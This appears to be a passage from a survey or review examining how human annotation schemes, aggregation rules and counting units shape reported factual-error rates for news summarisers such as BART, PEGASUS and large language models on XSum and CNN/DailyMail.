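Forcing a choice between similar summaries does not always help. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence but not for repetition, where most summaries received the top score because they repeated nothing. Workers who have to rank equally good summaries may guess. Annotators in a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also had trouble ranking chatbot replies that were all reasonable, so the study used a yes/no question instead.

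### Longer scales and value learning

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues tried to improve both methods. Extending the rating scale from five points to ten raised every reliability figure, and workers used the extremes more. But split-half reliability on CNN/DailyMail rose only from 45.61 to 51.36, still far below that of best-worst scaling.

On XSum, the three workers did not all give the same answer for 92% of summaries with a five-point scale, 96% with a ten-point scale and 70% with best-worst scaling. Best-worst scaling has the lowest rate partly because it allows only three outcomes for a summary: best, worst or neither. Three workers choosing at random would all give a summary the same outcome about 16% of the time, compared with 4% on a five-point scale and 1% on a ten-point scale.

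*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found the same effect in a study of image quality. Five annotators agreed unanimously on 42% of pairwise comparisons but gave identical ratings to only 6% of images. Converting the ratings into pairwise preferences made the difference much smaller, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 for direct comparisons and 0.31 for converted ratings.

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues also checked whether workers used the same part of the rating scale. For each pair of workers on a block, they divided the overlap between the two workers' ranges of ratings by the full range the two covered. If one worker's ratings run from 1 to 4 and the other's from 2 to 5, the overlap is 2 and the full range is 4, giving 0.5. The average for the five-point scale was 0.88 on XSum and 0.67 on CNN/DailyMail. They suggest that workers use more of the scale on XSum because its summaries vary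 more in quality.

In another check, 43 workers repeated their annotations a week later, not having known they would be asked to. Their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. This change is larger than the gap between the best and worst systems on either corpus, although averaging over many ratings cancels out much of the variation. The paper gives no equivalent figure for best-worst scaling.

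The paper's variant of best-worst scaling, called value learning, also asks workers to rate the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. The final score is a weighted sum, so a large difference counts for more than a small one. The paper does not give the exact weights, but a simple version would add the size of the difference to the best summary's score and subtract it from the worst's. If the three workers in the Ebola example gave differences of 3, 3 and 2, A would score 8, B 0, C −2 and D −6.

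Value learning had the highest alpha and split-half reliability on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum it had the highest alpha, but the ten-point scale had slightly higher split-half reliability. Value learning also records some information about severity, but only relative to the other summaries, so annotators would record a small difference for four faithful summaries and for four equally wrong ones.

Some recent evaluations collect both ratings and rankings, but the two do not always measure the same quality. In *SCURank* (2026), workers rated the faithfulness of two summaries on a five-point scale and then chose the one they preferred overall. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), workers rated five summaries for factuality, informativeness and fluency, then ranked them from best to worst. A summary can rank first because it is clearer or more informative,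 even if it contains something the article does not support.

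## How do error rates differ between BART, PEGASUS and other summarisers?

A fair comparison of two summarisers uses the same articles, annotators and definition of an error for both. Cao and Wang compared BART and PEGASUS this way for CLIFF. On XSum, their annotators found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's. Not all studies with other annotation schemes find that PEGASUS makes fewer errors than BART. In studies with human annotators, large language models make far fewer errors on news than models trained on XSum.

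### CLIFF's annotation of BART and PEGASUS

Cao and Wang took 150 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail and summarised every article with both BART and PEGASUS, which gave 600 summaries. They hired two fluent English speakers with long experience of evaluating summaries. Each page showed an article with both models' summaries, and the annotators marked spans of whole words. After every 50 items, they discussed and settled their disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa, presumably from before these discussions, was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, so they often marked different text at first.

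Under the guidelines, annotators looked for spans in the summary that the article contradicted or did not contain. They marked a span as an intrinsic error if it misconstrued something in the article. Otherwise they searched Wikipedia and marked the span as world knowledge if Wikipedia confirmed it, or as an extrinsic error if not.

One example in the guidelines concerns Isis Academy, an Oxford school named after a stretch of the Thames. It changed its name because of the association with the militant group ISIS. The summary says the school was named after the militants, which is an intrinsic error. Another example concerns Khalil Dale, an aid worker who was kidnapped in Quetta and later killed by his captors. The summary blames "Islamist militants", which is an extrinsic error because neither the article nor Wikipedia supports it. The summary also says he died in Pakistan, which is world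 knowledge because Quetta is a Pakistani city.

CLIFF's error rates don't include true information that a summary adds to the article if Wikipedia covers it. If a summary added a parish councillor's correct first name and Wikipedia didn't mention it, the name would still count as an extrinsic error.

The paper's text gives exact rates only for extrinsic errors on XSum; the intrinsic and CNN/DailyMail rates appear only in a chart. Extrinsic errors are more common than intrinsic errors on both corpora, especially on XSum, where 58.7% of BART summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS summaries contain them. The shares of XSum summaries with any error are probably higher, because some summaries may contain only intrinsic errors.

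Cao and Wang attribute PEGASUS's lower error rate to its larger pre-training data. But the models also differ in size (568 million parameters for PEGASUS and 400 million for BART) and in their pre-training task, so the comparison doesn't establish why PEGASUS did better on these articles.

### How large is the gap between them?

The percentages correspond to 88 of BART's 150 summaries and 66 of PEGASUS's, a gap of 22 summaries or 14.7 percentage points. Another sample of 150 articles would give a somewhat different gap. If the two sets of summaries were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

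√(0.587 × 0.413 / 150 + 0.440 × 0.560 / 150) ≈ 0.057.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 3.5 to 26 points. PEGASUS is probably better by this measure, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage to a very large one.

The samples are not independent, however, because both models summarised the same articles. An article that omits a politician's first name may tempt both models to supply one. Articles on which both models err, or neither does, contribute nothing to the gap. A paired analysis uses only b, the number of articles where BART alone has an extrinsic error, and c, the number where PEGASUS alone has one. With n articles,

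gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The published percentages fix b − c at 22 but do not reveal b and c themselves. The table shows three possibilities.

| How the models' errors overlap | BART alone (b) | PEGASUS alone (c) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than by chance | 49 | 27 | 3.5 to 26 points |
| Often on the same articles | 32 | 10 | 6.5 to 23 points |
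| PEGASUS errs only where BART does | 22 | 0 | 9 to 20 points |

Pairing would leave the estimate at 14.7 points but probably narrow the interval. Cao and Wang released their annotations, so anyone can count b and c. Neither calculation allows for mistakes in the labels. The same two people judged both models, though, so a generally strict or lenient annotator would affect both rates.

### DeFacto's corrections of PEGASUS

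DeFacto covers only PEGASUS but is much larger. Liu and colleagues collected judgements on 2,561 PEGASUS summaries, about 1,500 from XSum's validation set and 1,000 from its test set. The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had passed a test of three sample tasks. They earned $1.20 to $2.00 per summary, based on $12 an hour.

Each worker completed up to six steps:

1. Decide whether the article supports everything in the summary.
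2. If not, say whether the summary contains intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors or both.
3. Explain the decision in writing.
4. Select a sentence from the article as evidence.
5. Write instructions for correcting the summary, using templates such as "remove" and "replace".
6. Edit the summary with as few changes as possible.

In one example, PEGASUS wrote that a biscuit factory in Wirral was to close with the loss of 342 jobs. The worker objected that the article placed the factory in Moreton and mentioned 342 families, not jobs. The corrected summary says that a Moreton factory is to close, "affecting 342 families". Moreton is in Wirral, so the original location was true, but it is an error under DeFacto's rule because the article does not mention Wirral.

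Workers found errors in 71.1% of the summaries. Extrinsic errors occurred in 58.8%, intrinsic errors in 22.0% and both types in 9.6%. The extrinsic rate is higher than CLIFF's 44.0% for PEGASUS partly because CLIFF doesn't count additions as errors if Wikipedia confirms them.

The sample is large enough that the 95% sampling interval for the overall error rate is only about ±1.8 percentage points. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty, because most summaries had a single annotator. On the 100 summaries with three annotators, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.53 for whether a summary had any error, 0.56 for extrinsic errors and only 0.19 for intrinsic errors. The intrinsic rate is therefore much less reliable than the extrinsic rate. Annotators also missed errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries labelled consistent and found errors in 128.

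The corrections show what was wrong in more detail than the labels do. Workers needed an average of 1.52 instructions per faulty summary, most often to remove or replace something. They usually removed extrinsic errors because the article contained nothing to replace them with. In a summary about the footballer Michael O'Halloran, for instance, a worker deleted two first names and the fact that Tommy Wright managed St Johnstone. Other corrections changed what a statement was about. In one PEGASUS summary, critics called Lancashire County Council's decision to stop composting waste "catastrophic", but the worker understood the article to describe the composting programme itself as the catastrophe.

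### Other comparisons on XSum

Crowd workers in the study by Xiangru Tang, Fabbri and colleagues instead ranked BART above PEGASUS on XSum, narrowly in ratings and by a wider margin in best-worst scaling. This may be because CLIFF's published rates count summaries with extrinsic errors, whereas a rating can also reflect intrinsic errors and how serious each error is. The evidence for PEGASUS's advantage therefore concerns only how often it adds unsupported information.

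Differences from older systems are easier to establish. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries from the four older systems in FRANK. BertS2S had the lowest rate at 83%, and PtGen exceeded 96%. With 250 summaries from each system, sampling error alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of more than 13 points.

Newer models make fewer errors on XSum, but the proportions of error types have hardly changed. When Tang and colleagues pooled the datasets that label error types, extrinsic errors made up about 70% of the total for XSum models of every generation, from the pointer-generator to BART and PEGASUS. This is consistent with the explanation that the models learn from their shared training corpus to add information.

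The content of the errors varies between systems. Chen and colleagues calculated how many of the hallucinated summaries in XSumFaith contained a hallucinated name or quantity, and compared this with how many their program recognised as hallucinated.

| Summariser | Hallucinated summaries with an error in a name or quantity | Hallucinated summaries the program recognised |
|---|---|---|
| TransS2S | 80% | 57% |
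| PtGen | 65% | 58% |
| TConvS2S | 64% | 62% |
| BertS2S | 57% | 38% |

The program checks only names and quantities, so it misses more of BertS2S's errors than of the other three systems'. Comparing the four systems with it would therefore overstate BertS2S's advantage.

Chen and colleagues also had experts judge 95 BART summaries, and the experts found extrinsic errors in 71.7% of them. This is not BART's general error rate, because the sample came only from the 13.3% of BART's summaries that the program had chosen to change. Summaries that already looked suspicious will contain more errors than a random sample.

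Training can matter as much as the choice of model. Cao and Wang fine-tuned another version of BART with contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent correct summaries differently from incorrect ones. As incorrect examples, they used summaries generated by BART that contained a name or number it had given a low probability. Three judges compared the contrastively trained version's summaries with ordinary BART's on 100 articles from each corpus.

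| Corpus | New version more accurate | Tied | Ordinary BART more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 31.3% | 61.7% | 7.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 20.0% | 77.7% | 2.3% |

The new version did better on both corpora, although the judges saw ordinary BART's errors highlighted, which may have made improvements easier to notice than new mistakes. On XSum, the judges found ordinary BART more informative in 13.0% of comparisons and the new version more informative in 8.7%. BART's error rate therefore depends on which version is tested.

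### Why do fine-tuned models err so often on XSum?

Fine-tuning on XSum trains a model to reproduce reference summaries that contain details missing from the articles. In DeFacto, correcting PEGASUS's summaries lowered their ROUGE score for single-word overlap with the references from 48.0 to 40.3, and for two-word sequences from 25.5 to 18.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that PEGASUS's summaries and the references contain similar errors, so deleting an error also deletes matching words. The corrected summaries are also shorter, which could account for part of the drop. Either way, a developer who selected models by ROUGE would tend to prefer the uncorrected output.

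If the article lacks a detail that reference summaries usually include, the model has to guess. Cao and Wang looked at the probabilities that models gave to the first part of each name and number. In a summary about Wayne Rooney's testimonial match, BART gave "Wayne", which was correct but not in the article, a probability of 0.92. It gave the start of "Manchester City", the wrong opponent, only 0.10. The rest of a wrong name tends to have a high probability, because few continuations are likely after a word like "Manchester". The finished sentence reads fluently, and readers can't tell from it that the name began with a low-probability word.

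A cut-off of 0.21 for the first part of a name or number identified errors fairly well on XSum, with an F1 score of 74 out of 100. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged items that are errors. On CNN/DailyMail the score was only 40, which may mean that fewer of the errors there are guesses, though F1 also tends to be lower where errors are rarer.

Song, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency*, tested how much summarisers rely on the articles they summarise. They fine-tuned BART on each corpus with three training objectives, then gave the models either the matching articles or shuffled ones. The less factually consistent models relied less on the article. A model that has learned what a BBC opening line typically contains can write a plausible one while using little of the article.

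### Why are error rates lower on CNN/DailyMail?

The references in CNN/DailyMail follow their articles much more closely than those in XSum, so a model trained on them learns to copy or lightly reword. The effect is clearest for the pointer-generator, the only architecture FRANK tests on both corpora. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one error.

| Summariser | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
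|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 74% | not tested |
| Bottom-Up | 62% | not tested |
| BART | 27% | not tested |
| PtGen | 26% | over 96% |
| BERTSum | 23% | not tested |
| BertS2S | not tested | 83% |
| All systems tested | 43% | 92% |

The pointer-generator's error rate differs by about 70 points between the corpora, although its design, the annotation scheme and the pool of workers were the same. Pagnoni and colleagues point out that on CNN/DailyMail the model often copies whole sentences, which are unlikely to contain errors. This also explains why its error rate there matches that of the much more capable BART. The differences between BART, the pointer-generator and BERTSum are small enough to be due to chance, with about 250 summaries each.

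The contrast is even stronger per sentence. CNN/DailyMail summaries average three sentences, so if errors occurred independently, BART's 27% would mean an error in only about 10% of sentences. XSum summaries have just one sentence, so their error rate is the same per sentence as per summary.

It is hard to tell whether BART or PEGASUS makes more factual errors on CNN/DailyMail. In SummEval, the experts' average consistency ratings for the two were within a tenth of a point of each other. Tang and colleagues found that a larger share of BART's errors were intrinsic errors in noun phrases, but this does not show how many errors BART made. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) ranked BART best of ten summarisers, based on errors that annotators marked under a scheme called PolyTope. PolyTope also penalises omissions and unnecessary additions, so a good score does not necessarily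 mean fewer unfaithful statements.

### How do large language models compare?

A large language model can summarise an article from a written instruction, without training on XSum's references. This made a large difference in the experiment by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, where Instruct Davinci scored 0.97 out of 1 for faithfulness on XSum and PEGASUS scored 0.57 under the same scheme.

Human annotations from 2025 suggest that errors are now uncommon but have not disappeared. Ding and colleagues' annotators judged 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful. The summaries in their dataset average about five sentences. If GPT-5's were of similar length and its errors were independent, about a quarter of its summaries would contain an unfaithful sentence. This figure does not show how GPT-5 would do on BART's task of writing a single opening line, because a five-sentence summary has more room for errors.

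Differences between current models can also be large outside English. In *AraHalluEval* (2025), people checked 100 Arabic summaries from each of 12 language models. Allam had the lowest average hallucination score, 0.215, and the highest human rating, 5. The score is an average over the study's own error categories, not the share of summaries with an error.

Much of the other recent evidence comes from detectors instead of people. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which a model trained by the company Vectara judges summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. In December 2024 the rates of inconsistent summaries included:

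| Model | Inconsistent summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 27.8% |

The two smallest models, with about half a billion and two billion parameters, did far worse than the others. The best models' low error rates may be too low, because detectors can miss the subtle errors that strong models make. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that earlier detectors could not reliably find the errors in GPT-3's summaries.

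Large language models do not always get the best automatic scores. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* scored summaries of BBC-style news by asking questions about them and checking the answers. All the models reached roughly 80% consistency, with BART slightly ahead. Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Falcon-40B hallucinated more than GPT-3.5 or the fine-tuned summarisers. The differences between models were much smaller than the scoring method's estimated error, so the ranking is unreliable.

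*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* compared summarisers on XSum using AlignScore, an automatic detector whose higher scores indicate better support from the article.

| Model | Training on XSum's references | AlignScore | After extra training for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 61.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Yes | 59.7 | 75.8 |
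| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | No, only an instruction | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | No, only an instruction | 82.5 | 83.2 |

GPT-J has about 15 times as many parameters as BART but scored slightly lower after training on the same references. The models given only an instruction scored more than 20 points higher. This fits the view that XSum's references cause many of the errors, although Llama and DeepSeek-R1 are also newer and had more training of other kinds.

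With the extra training, BART matched the language models. For each article, the researchers generated two similar summaries and trained the model to prefer the one that two other detectors both rated more consistent. No human judges checked the result, so some of the gain may reflect features that raise detector scores.

The scores also depended on how the model chose words. Ordinary BART scored 61.9 with beam search, which keeps several promising versions of a sentence and selects the most probable, but 19.2 when it picked each word at random according to its probability. Llama's score fell less, from 86.1 to 67.3. Random choice produces more of the unlikely names and numbers that Cao and Wang found to be a sign of extrinsic errors.

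## Why do the same summaries get different error rates?

For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues reused XSum summaries by PtGen, TConvS2S, TransS2S and BertS2S that Maynez and colleagues had collected for XSumFaith, and asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge them. The texts are identical, so any difference in error rates must come from the annotation or from the choice of articles (500 in XSumFaith, 250 in FRANK).

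| Summariser | XSumFaith: hallucinated | FRANK: incorrect | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3% | 96.9% | 21.6 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 89.8% | 11.3 |
| TransS2S | 79.3% | 96.9% | 17.6 |
| BertS2S | 73.1% | 83.7% | 10.6 |
| Average | 76.6% | 91.8% | 15.3 |

Every system has a higher error rate in FRANK than in XSumFaith, and the ranking also changes. PtGen is second best in XSumFaith, 2.2 points behind BertS2S, but shares last place in FRANK, 13.2 points behind.

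### Could the choice of articles explain the gap?

FRANK's XSum articles appear to be a subset of XSumFaith's. When Tang and colleagues pooled the datasets and deleted duplicate summaries, no FRANK summaries remained in the XSum half of their collection. A subset can contain harder articles by chance, especially if it is small.

The published FRANK error rates are probably based on fewer than 250 articles per corpus. None of the four XSum percentages corresponds to a whole number of summaries out of 250, but all four do out of 98 (95, 88, 95 and 82 incorrect summaries). The CNN/DailyMail percentages in the same appendix all correspond to whole numbers out of 147. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 60.0% of all the summaries contain an error. Samples of 98 and 147 articles give that figure (676 incorrect summaries out of 1,127), whereas 250 articles from each corpus would give about 65%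 at the same rates. Their paper does not mention a smaller sample, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

If n articles are drawn at random from XSumFaith's N = 500, and a share p of a system's 500 summaries is hallucinated, the standard error of the share in the subset is

√(p(1 − p) / n × (N − n) / (N − 1)).

For BertS2S, with p = 0.731 and n = 98, this is 0.040, so the draw of articles could easily move the rate by about 8 points either way. With n = 250, the shift could be about 4 points. All four differences in the table are larger than 8 points. Chance may have contributed to the two smaller differences, for TConvS2S and BertS2S, but it is unlikely to have produced them alone.

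### Ungrammatical summaries

FRANK counts a sentence as an error if it is too garbled to understand, whereas XSumFaith's rates cover only hallucinations. This difference affects PtGen most, since 13% of its incorrect summaries in FRANK have a grammatical error, compared with 1% to 3% for the other systems.

The grammatical error category would raise the error rate most if every summary with a grammatical error had no other fault and so would count as correct without the category.

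| Summariser | FRANK | FRANK without grammatical errors, at the lowest | XSumFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 83.7% | 81.2% | 73.1% |
| PtGen | 96.9% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 89.8% | 88.9% | 78.5% |
| TransS2S | 96.9% | 95.9% | 79.3% |

The systems are now in the same order in both datasets. Garbled sentences may therefore be the main reason PtGen does so much worse in FRANK, although some of them probably contain hallucinations too. They explain little of the difference for the other three systems.

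FRANK's interface also gave workers access to each article's web page. If those pages included the BBC's opening line, workers could have found support for names and dates missing from the XSum version. That would lower FRANK's error rate, so it cannot explain why the rate is higher.

### How many annotators have to agree?

XSumFaith requires all three annotators to mark the same word, while FRANK requires only two of three workers to find an error anywhere in the sentence.

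Suppose a summary of the Ebola article says that the FDA approved the vaccine "after a meeting in Washington". The article mentions neither a meeting nor Washington. Annotator 1 accepts Washington as the obvious place for a US agency and marks "after a meeting". Annotator 2 marks "meeting in Washington". Annotator 3 assumes that any approval involves a meeting and marks "in Washington".

| | after | a | meeting | in | Washington |
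|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | marked | marked | marked | | |
| Annotator 2 | | | marked | marked | marked |
| Annotator 3 | | | | marked | marked |
| Total marks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three annotators object to the summary and their spans overlap, but no word has three marks because annotators 1 and 3 have no word in common. The summary is therefore faithful under XSumFaith's rule but unfaithful by majority vote. If each annotator marks one unbroken span and every pair of spans overlaps, all three spans share at least one word.

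Majority voting can mean that two annotators must mark the same word, or only that two of them must mark something. The next table applies four rules to the Washington example (case A) and to two variations. In case B, one annotator marks only "meeting", another marks only "Washington" and the third marks nothing. In case C, a single annotator marks "Washington".

| A summary is unfaithful if | Case A | Case B | Case C |
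|---|---|---|---|
| all three mark the same word | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| at least two mark the same word | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| at least two mark any word | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| at least one marks any word | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

Each rule covers every error that the rule above it covers, so the error rate cannot fall from one row to the next.

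The choice between requiring at least two of three annotators to object and requiring all three matters most for borderline summaries. If each annotator independently has a probability q of objecting to a summary, at least two object with probability 3q² − 2q³ and all three object with probability q³.

| Chance that one annotator objects | All three object | At least two object | At least one objects |
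|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a summary counts as wrong only when every annotator rejects it, a summary that four out of five people would reject still has about an even chance of passing. XSumFaith's rule is even more lenient, because the annotators must also agree on at least one word that is wrong.

Later uses of XSumFaith show how large the effect is on real data. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) converted the annotations into yes-or-no labels for the SummaC benchmark, and only 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries are consistent in that version. Under the original rule, 21% to 27% of the generated summaries are faithful, depending on the system. The figure for the reference summaries is 23%, so including them cannot explain the drop.

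Laban and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three annotators' marks. They probably took a majority vote on whether the summary contained any hallucination. *TRUE* converts the same data this way, and in the version of it that Nahum and colleagues examined, 10.6% of summaries are consistent, almost the same share as in Laban and colleagues' version. Goyal and Durrett, who used the data to train and test a detector, counted a summary as wrong if any word in it was marked, but they do not specify how many annotators had to mark the word.

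If SummaC does use a majority vote, it offers a way to estimate how much of the gap between XSumFaith and FRANK comes from the aggregation rule. SummaC's figure includes the references, so the rate for the four systems alone has to be worked out:

- SummaC labels about 255 of the 2,500 summaries consistent.
- Any summary that passes a majority vote also passes XSumFaith's original rule, so at most 23.1% of the 500 references, or about 115, can be among them.
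- The four systems therefore account for between 140 and 255 of the consistent summaries, out of 2,000.

That puts their error rate between 87% and 93%, compared with 76.6% under the original rule and 91.8% in FRANK. Changing the rule would close at least two thirds of the average gap, and possibly all of it. SummaC does not give the shares for each system, so we can't repeat the calculation for PtGen or BertS2S separately.

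Disagreement about error types may lower XSumFaith's published rates further. Maynez and colleagues describe the combined rate as the union of intrinsic and extrinsic errors. If they calculated it from the separate intrinsic and extrinsic columns, a word that all three annotators marked would count only if all three also gave it the same type. A summary whose only marked word got two "extrinsic" labels and one "intrinsic" label would then count as faithful. Readers can check this in the released data, because the *XSum Hallucination Annotations* dataset on Hugging Face lists the type, position and annotator of every span.

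The aggregation rule also changes how good a detector appears to be. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual learning of frontier models, tests models on SummaC's version of XSumFaith and scores them by plain accuracy. A model that always answered "unfaithful" would score about 90% on SummaC's labels, but only 77% on labels produced by the original rule.

### Ninety-eight conflicting labels

Two datasets can have the same error rate but different labels for the same summaries. Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries with opposite labels in XSumFaith and FRANK. They started from SummaC's yes-or-no labels, which give the two datasets similar overall error rates, so a stricter standard in one dataset cannot by itself explain the conflicts.

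FRANK has 1,000 XSum summaries, so about one label in ten conflicts. That may seem low, but nearly all of these summaries are wrong in both datasets, and two sets of labels with such high error rates would agree on about 83% of summaries by chance. Agreement on the faithful summaries is much weaker. If the published rates hold for all 1,000, about 82 are faithful in FRANK. If the machine summaries are as often consistent as SummaC's version as a whole, about 102 are faithful in XSumFaith. With 98 conflicts, the number that are faithful in both is

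(82 + 102 − 98) / 2 = 43.

Only about half of the summaries that FRANK's workers accepted would then be faithful in XSumFaith, so someone looking for reliably faithful XSum summaries would get quite different sets from the two datasets.

There would be more conflicts under XSumFaith's original rule. The two error rates differ by 15.3 points on average, so at least 15.3% of the summaries must have opposite labels. If FRANK's articles are typical of XSumFaith's, at least 150 of the 1,000 summaries would have conflicting labels.

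The datasets also differ in the types of error they record. Pagnoni and colleagues equate their out-of-article category with what Maynez and colleagues call extrinsic hallucinations, so the two should be about equally common among the incorrect summaries.

| Summariser | XSumFaith: hallucinated summaries with an extrinsic error | FRANK: incorrect summaries with an out-of-article error |
|---|---|---|
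| PtGen | 84% | 34% |
| TConvS2S | 91% | 45% |
| TransS2S | 86% | 44% |
| BertS2S | 88% | 38% |

Extrinsic errors are about twice as common in XSumFaith as out-of-article errors are in FRANK. The most likely reason is that FRANK's annotators could label an invented name as an entity error or an invented date as a circumstance error, while both would be extrinsic errors in XSumFaith.

Tang and colleagues converted both datasets to a common taxonomy and found that the difference persisted. The proportions of extrinsic noun-phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors differed most. They attribute these differences to the difficulty of converting FRANK's categories and to its lack of a label for errors that cover the entire sentence. They conclude that the boundaries between error types vary across earlier studies.

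### Words, entities or whole summaries?

Error rates also depend on the annotation unit. In XEnt, Cao and colleagues found that the article did not support 32.3% of the entities in BART's summaries. The rates of 73% and above in XSumFaith are shares of summaries, so they are not directly comparable with XEnt's lower figure.

An approximate conversion is possible. XEnt has 2,838 entities in 800 summaries, or about 3.55 per summary. If a share h of entities is hallucinated and each entity is independent of the others, the share of summaries with at least one hallucinated entity is

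1 − (1 − h)^3.55.

With h = 0.323, the result is about 75%. If only entities that are false, unverifiable or intrinsic errors are counted, h falls to 0.168 and the result to about 48%. The same 800 summaries can therefore have an error rate of 17%, 32%, 48% or 75%, depending on the unit and on whether true additions count as errors.

The 75% and 48% estimates assume that errors occur independently. Errors are likely to cluster, though, because a model that misinterprets an article or lacks information about its subject may get several entities in the same sentence wrong. Clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer summaries, so the true shares are probably lower. If all the hallucinated entities were packed into as few summaries of average length as possible, only 32% of summaries would be affected.

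Variation in the number of entities per summary also lowers the estimate. If half the summaries had two entities and the other half about five, the average would be almost the same, but the 75% estimate would fall to about 70%. But XEnt labels only entities, so the share of summaries with any kind of error must be higher than the share with an entity error.

Goyal and Durrett's experiment on filtering XSum's training summaries shows how the unit affects the error rate, without any conversion. They ran their detector on summaries of about 11,000 test articles and calculated two rates from the same output.

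| Version of BART | Words flagged | Summaries with a flagged word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 74.0% |
| Loss truncation, which ignores the training examples that the model finds least probable | 31.1% | 70.9% |
| Training without the words that the detector flagged | 23.7% | 61.4% |

These judgements come from a detector rather than people, but they also show how strongly errors cluster. If 32.2% of words were wrong independently of each other, more than 99.9% of 20-word summaries would contain an error. The detector found errors in 74.0% of summaries. Wrong words often occur together in names and phrases, and the detector tends to flag words in groups because it judges the links between them. Errors in entities probably cluster less than errors in words, but there is no reason to expect them to be fully independent.

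The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are counted by word or by summary. Excluding the flagged words from training reduced the word-level error rate by about a quarter (from 32.2% to 23.7%) but the summary-level rate by only a sixth (from 74.0% to 61.4%). The summary-level rate fell less because a summary with three wrong phrases still counts as wrong even without two of them.

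### BART on XSum under each scheme

Neither XSumFaith nor FRANK contains BART's summaries of XSum articles. Several other datasets do, and they give a wide range of rates.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (XEnt) | Entities that are false, unverifiable or intrinsic errors | 2,838 entities | 16.8% |
| Cao and colleagues (XEnt) | All hallucinated entities, including true ones | 2,838 entities | 32.3% |
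| Estimate from XEnt | Summaries with a false, unverifiable or intrinsic entity | 800 summaries | about 48% |
| Wang and colleagues (QAGS) | Summaries that at least two of three workers call inconsistent | 239 summaries | 51.5% |
| Cao and Wang (CLIFF) | Summaries with an extrinsic error, excluding facts confirmed by Wikipedia | 150 summaries | 58.7% |
| Goyal and Durrett, crowd workers | "Incorrect" votes by seven workers per summary | 50 summaries | 62.6% |
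| Goyal and Durrett, detector | Summaries with a flagged word | about 11,000 summaries | 74.0% |
| Estimate from XEnt | Summaries with any hallucinated entity | 800 summaries | about 75% |
| Chen and colleagues | Summaries that experts judged unfaithful | 95 summaries that a program had selected as suspicious | 76.2% |

The table leaves out the ratings collected by Xiangru Tang, Fabbri and colleagues and the 100 summaries that Goyal and Durrett annotated themselves, because neither gives an error rate.

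The crowd-worker figure is derived from the mean factuality score of 37.4%, so it is a share of votes, not of summaries. Each of the 50 summaries received seven votes, and the total could be the same whether most workers rejected 18 of the summaries (36%) or all 50.

The instructions may also have raised the figure. Workers read that "Most of the claims will be at least mildly incorrect", so they probably looked harder for faults and judged doubtful cases more strictly. They saw three summaries of the same article together and had to copy the incorrect part of each into a box. The model also differed slightly from the usual BART because it had extra training on 50,000 examples.

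Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 58% for QAGS and 51% to 67% for CLIFF. With only 50 articles, the crowd-worker figure could be off by about 13 points in either direction. These three results are therefore compatible with a single underlying rate. They may still measure different things, because differences between the schemes may cancel out. For instance, restoring the story's opening line lowers the QAGS rate, and leaving out summaries with only intrinsic errors probably lowers CLIFF's.

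The largest gaps come from differences in what is counted, not from sampling. The 16.8% and 32.3% figures describe the same entities and differ entirely because of whether true additions count as errors. The gap between 32.3% and 75% comes from the unit being counted. Chen and colleagues' high rate, however, is due to how they selected their sample.

Other gaps have several causes that the published figures do not separate. XEnt's 75% estimate is 23 points above the QAGS rate, far more than sampling error would produce. Restoring the opening line probably accounts for part of this gap. The annotation method may also contribute, since XEnt annotators checked each name individually, while QAGS workers judged a whole sentence at once. If entity errors cluster, the true XEnt figure would also be lower than 75%. Only new annotations of the same BART summaries under both schemes would show how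 much each factor contributes.

CLIFF and XEnt are easier to compare because both used outside sources to separate true additions from other extrinsic errors. If only XEnt's non-factual hallucinations (14.8% of entities) are counted, the formula gives an error rate of 43% of summaries, compared with 58.7% in CLIFF. CLIFF's higher rate is to be expected, because its annotators could mark any word, including invented events and descriptions, not just entities.

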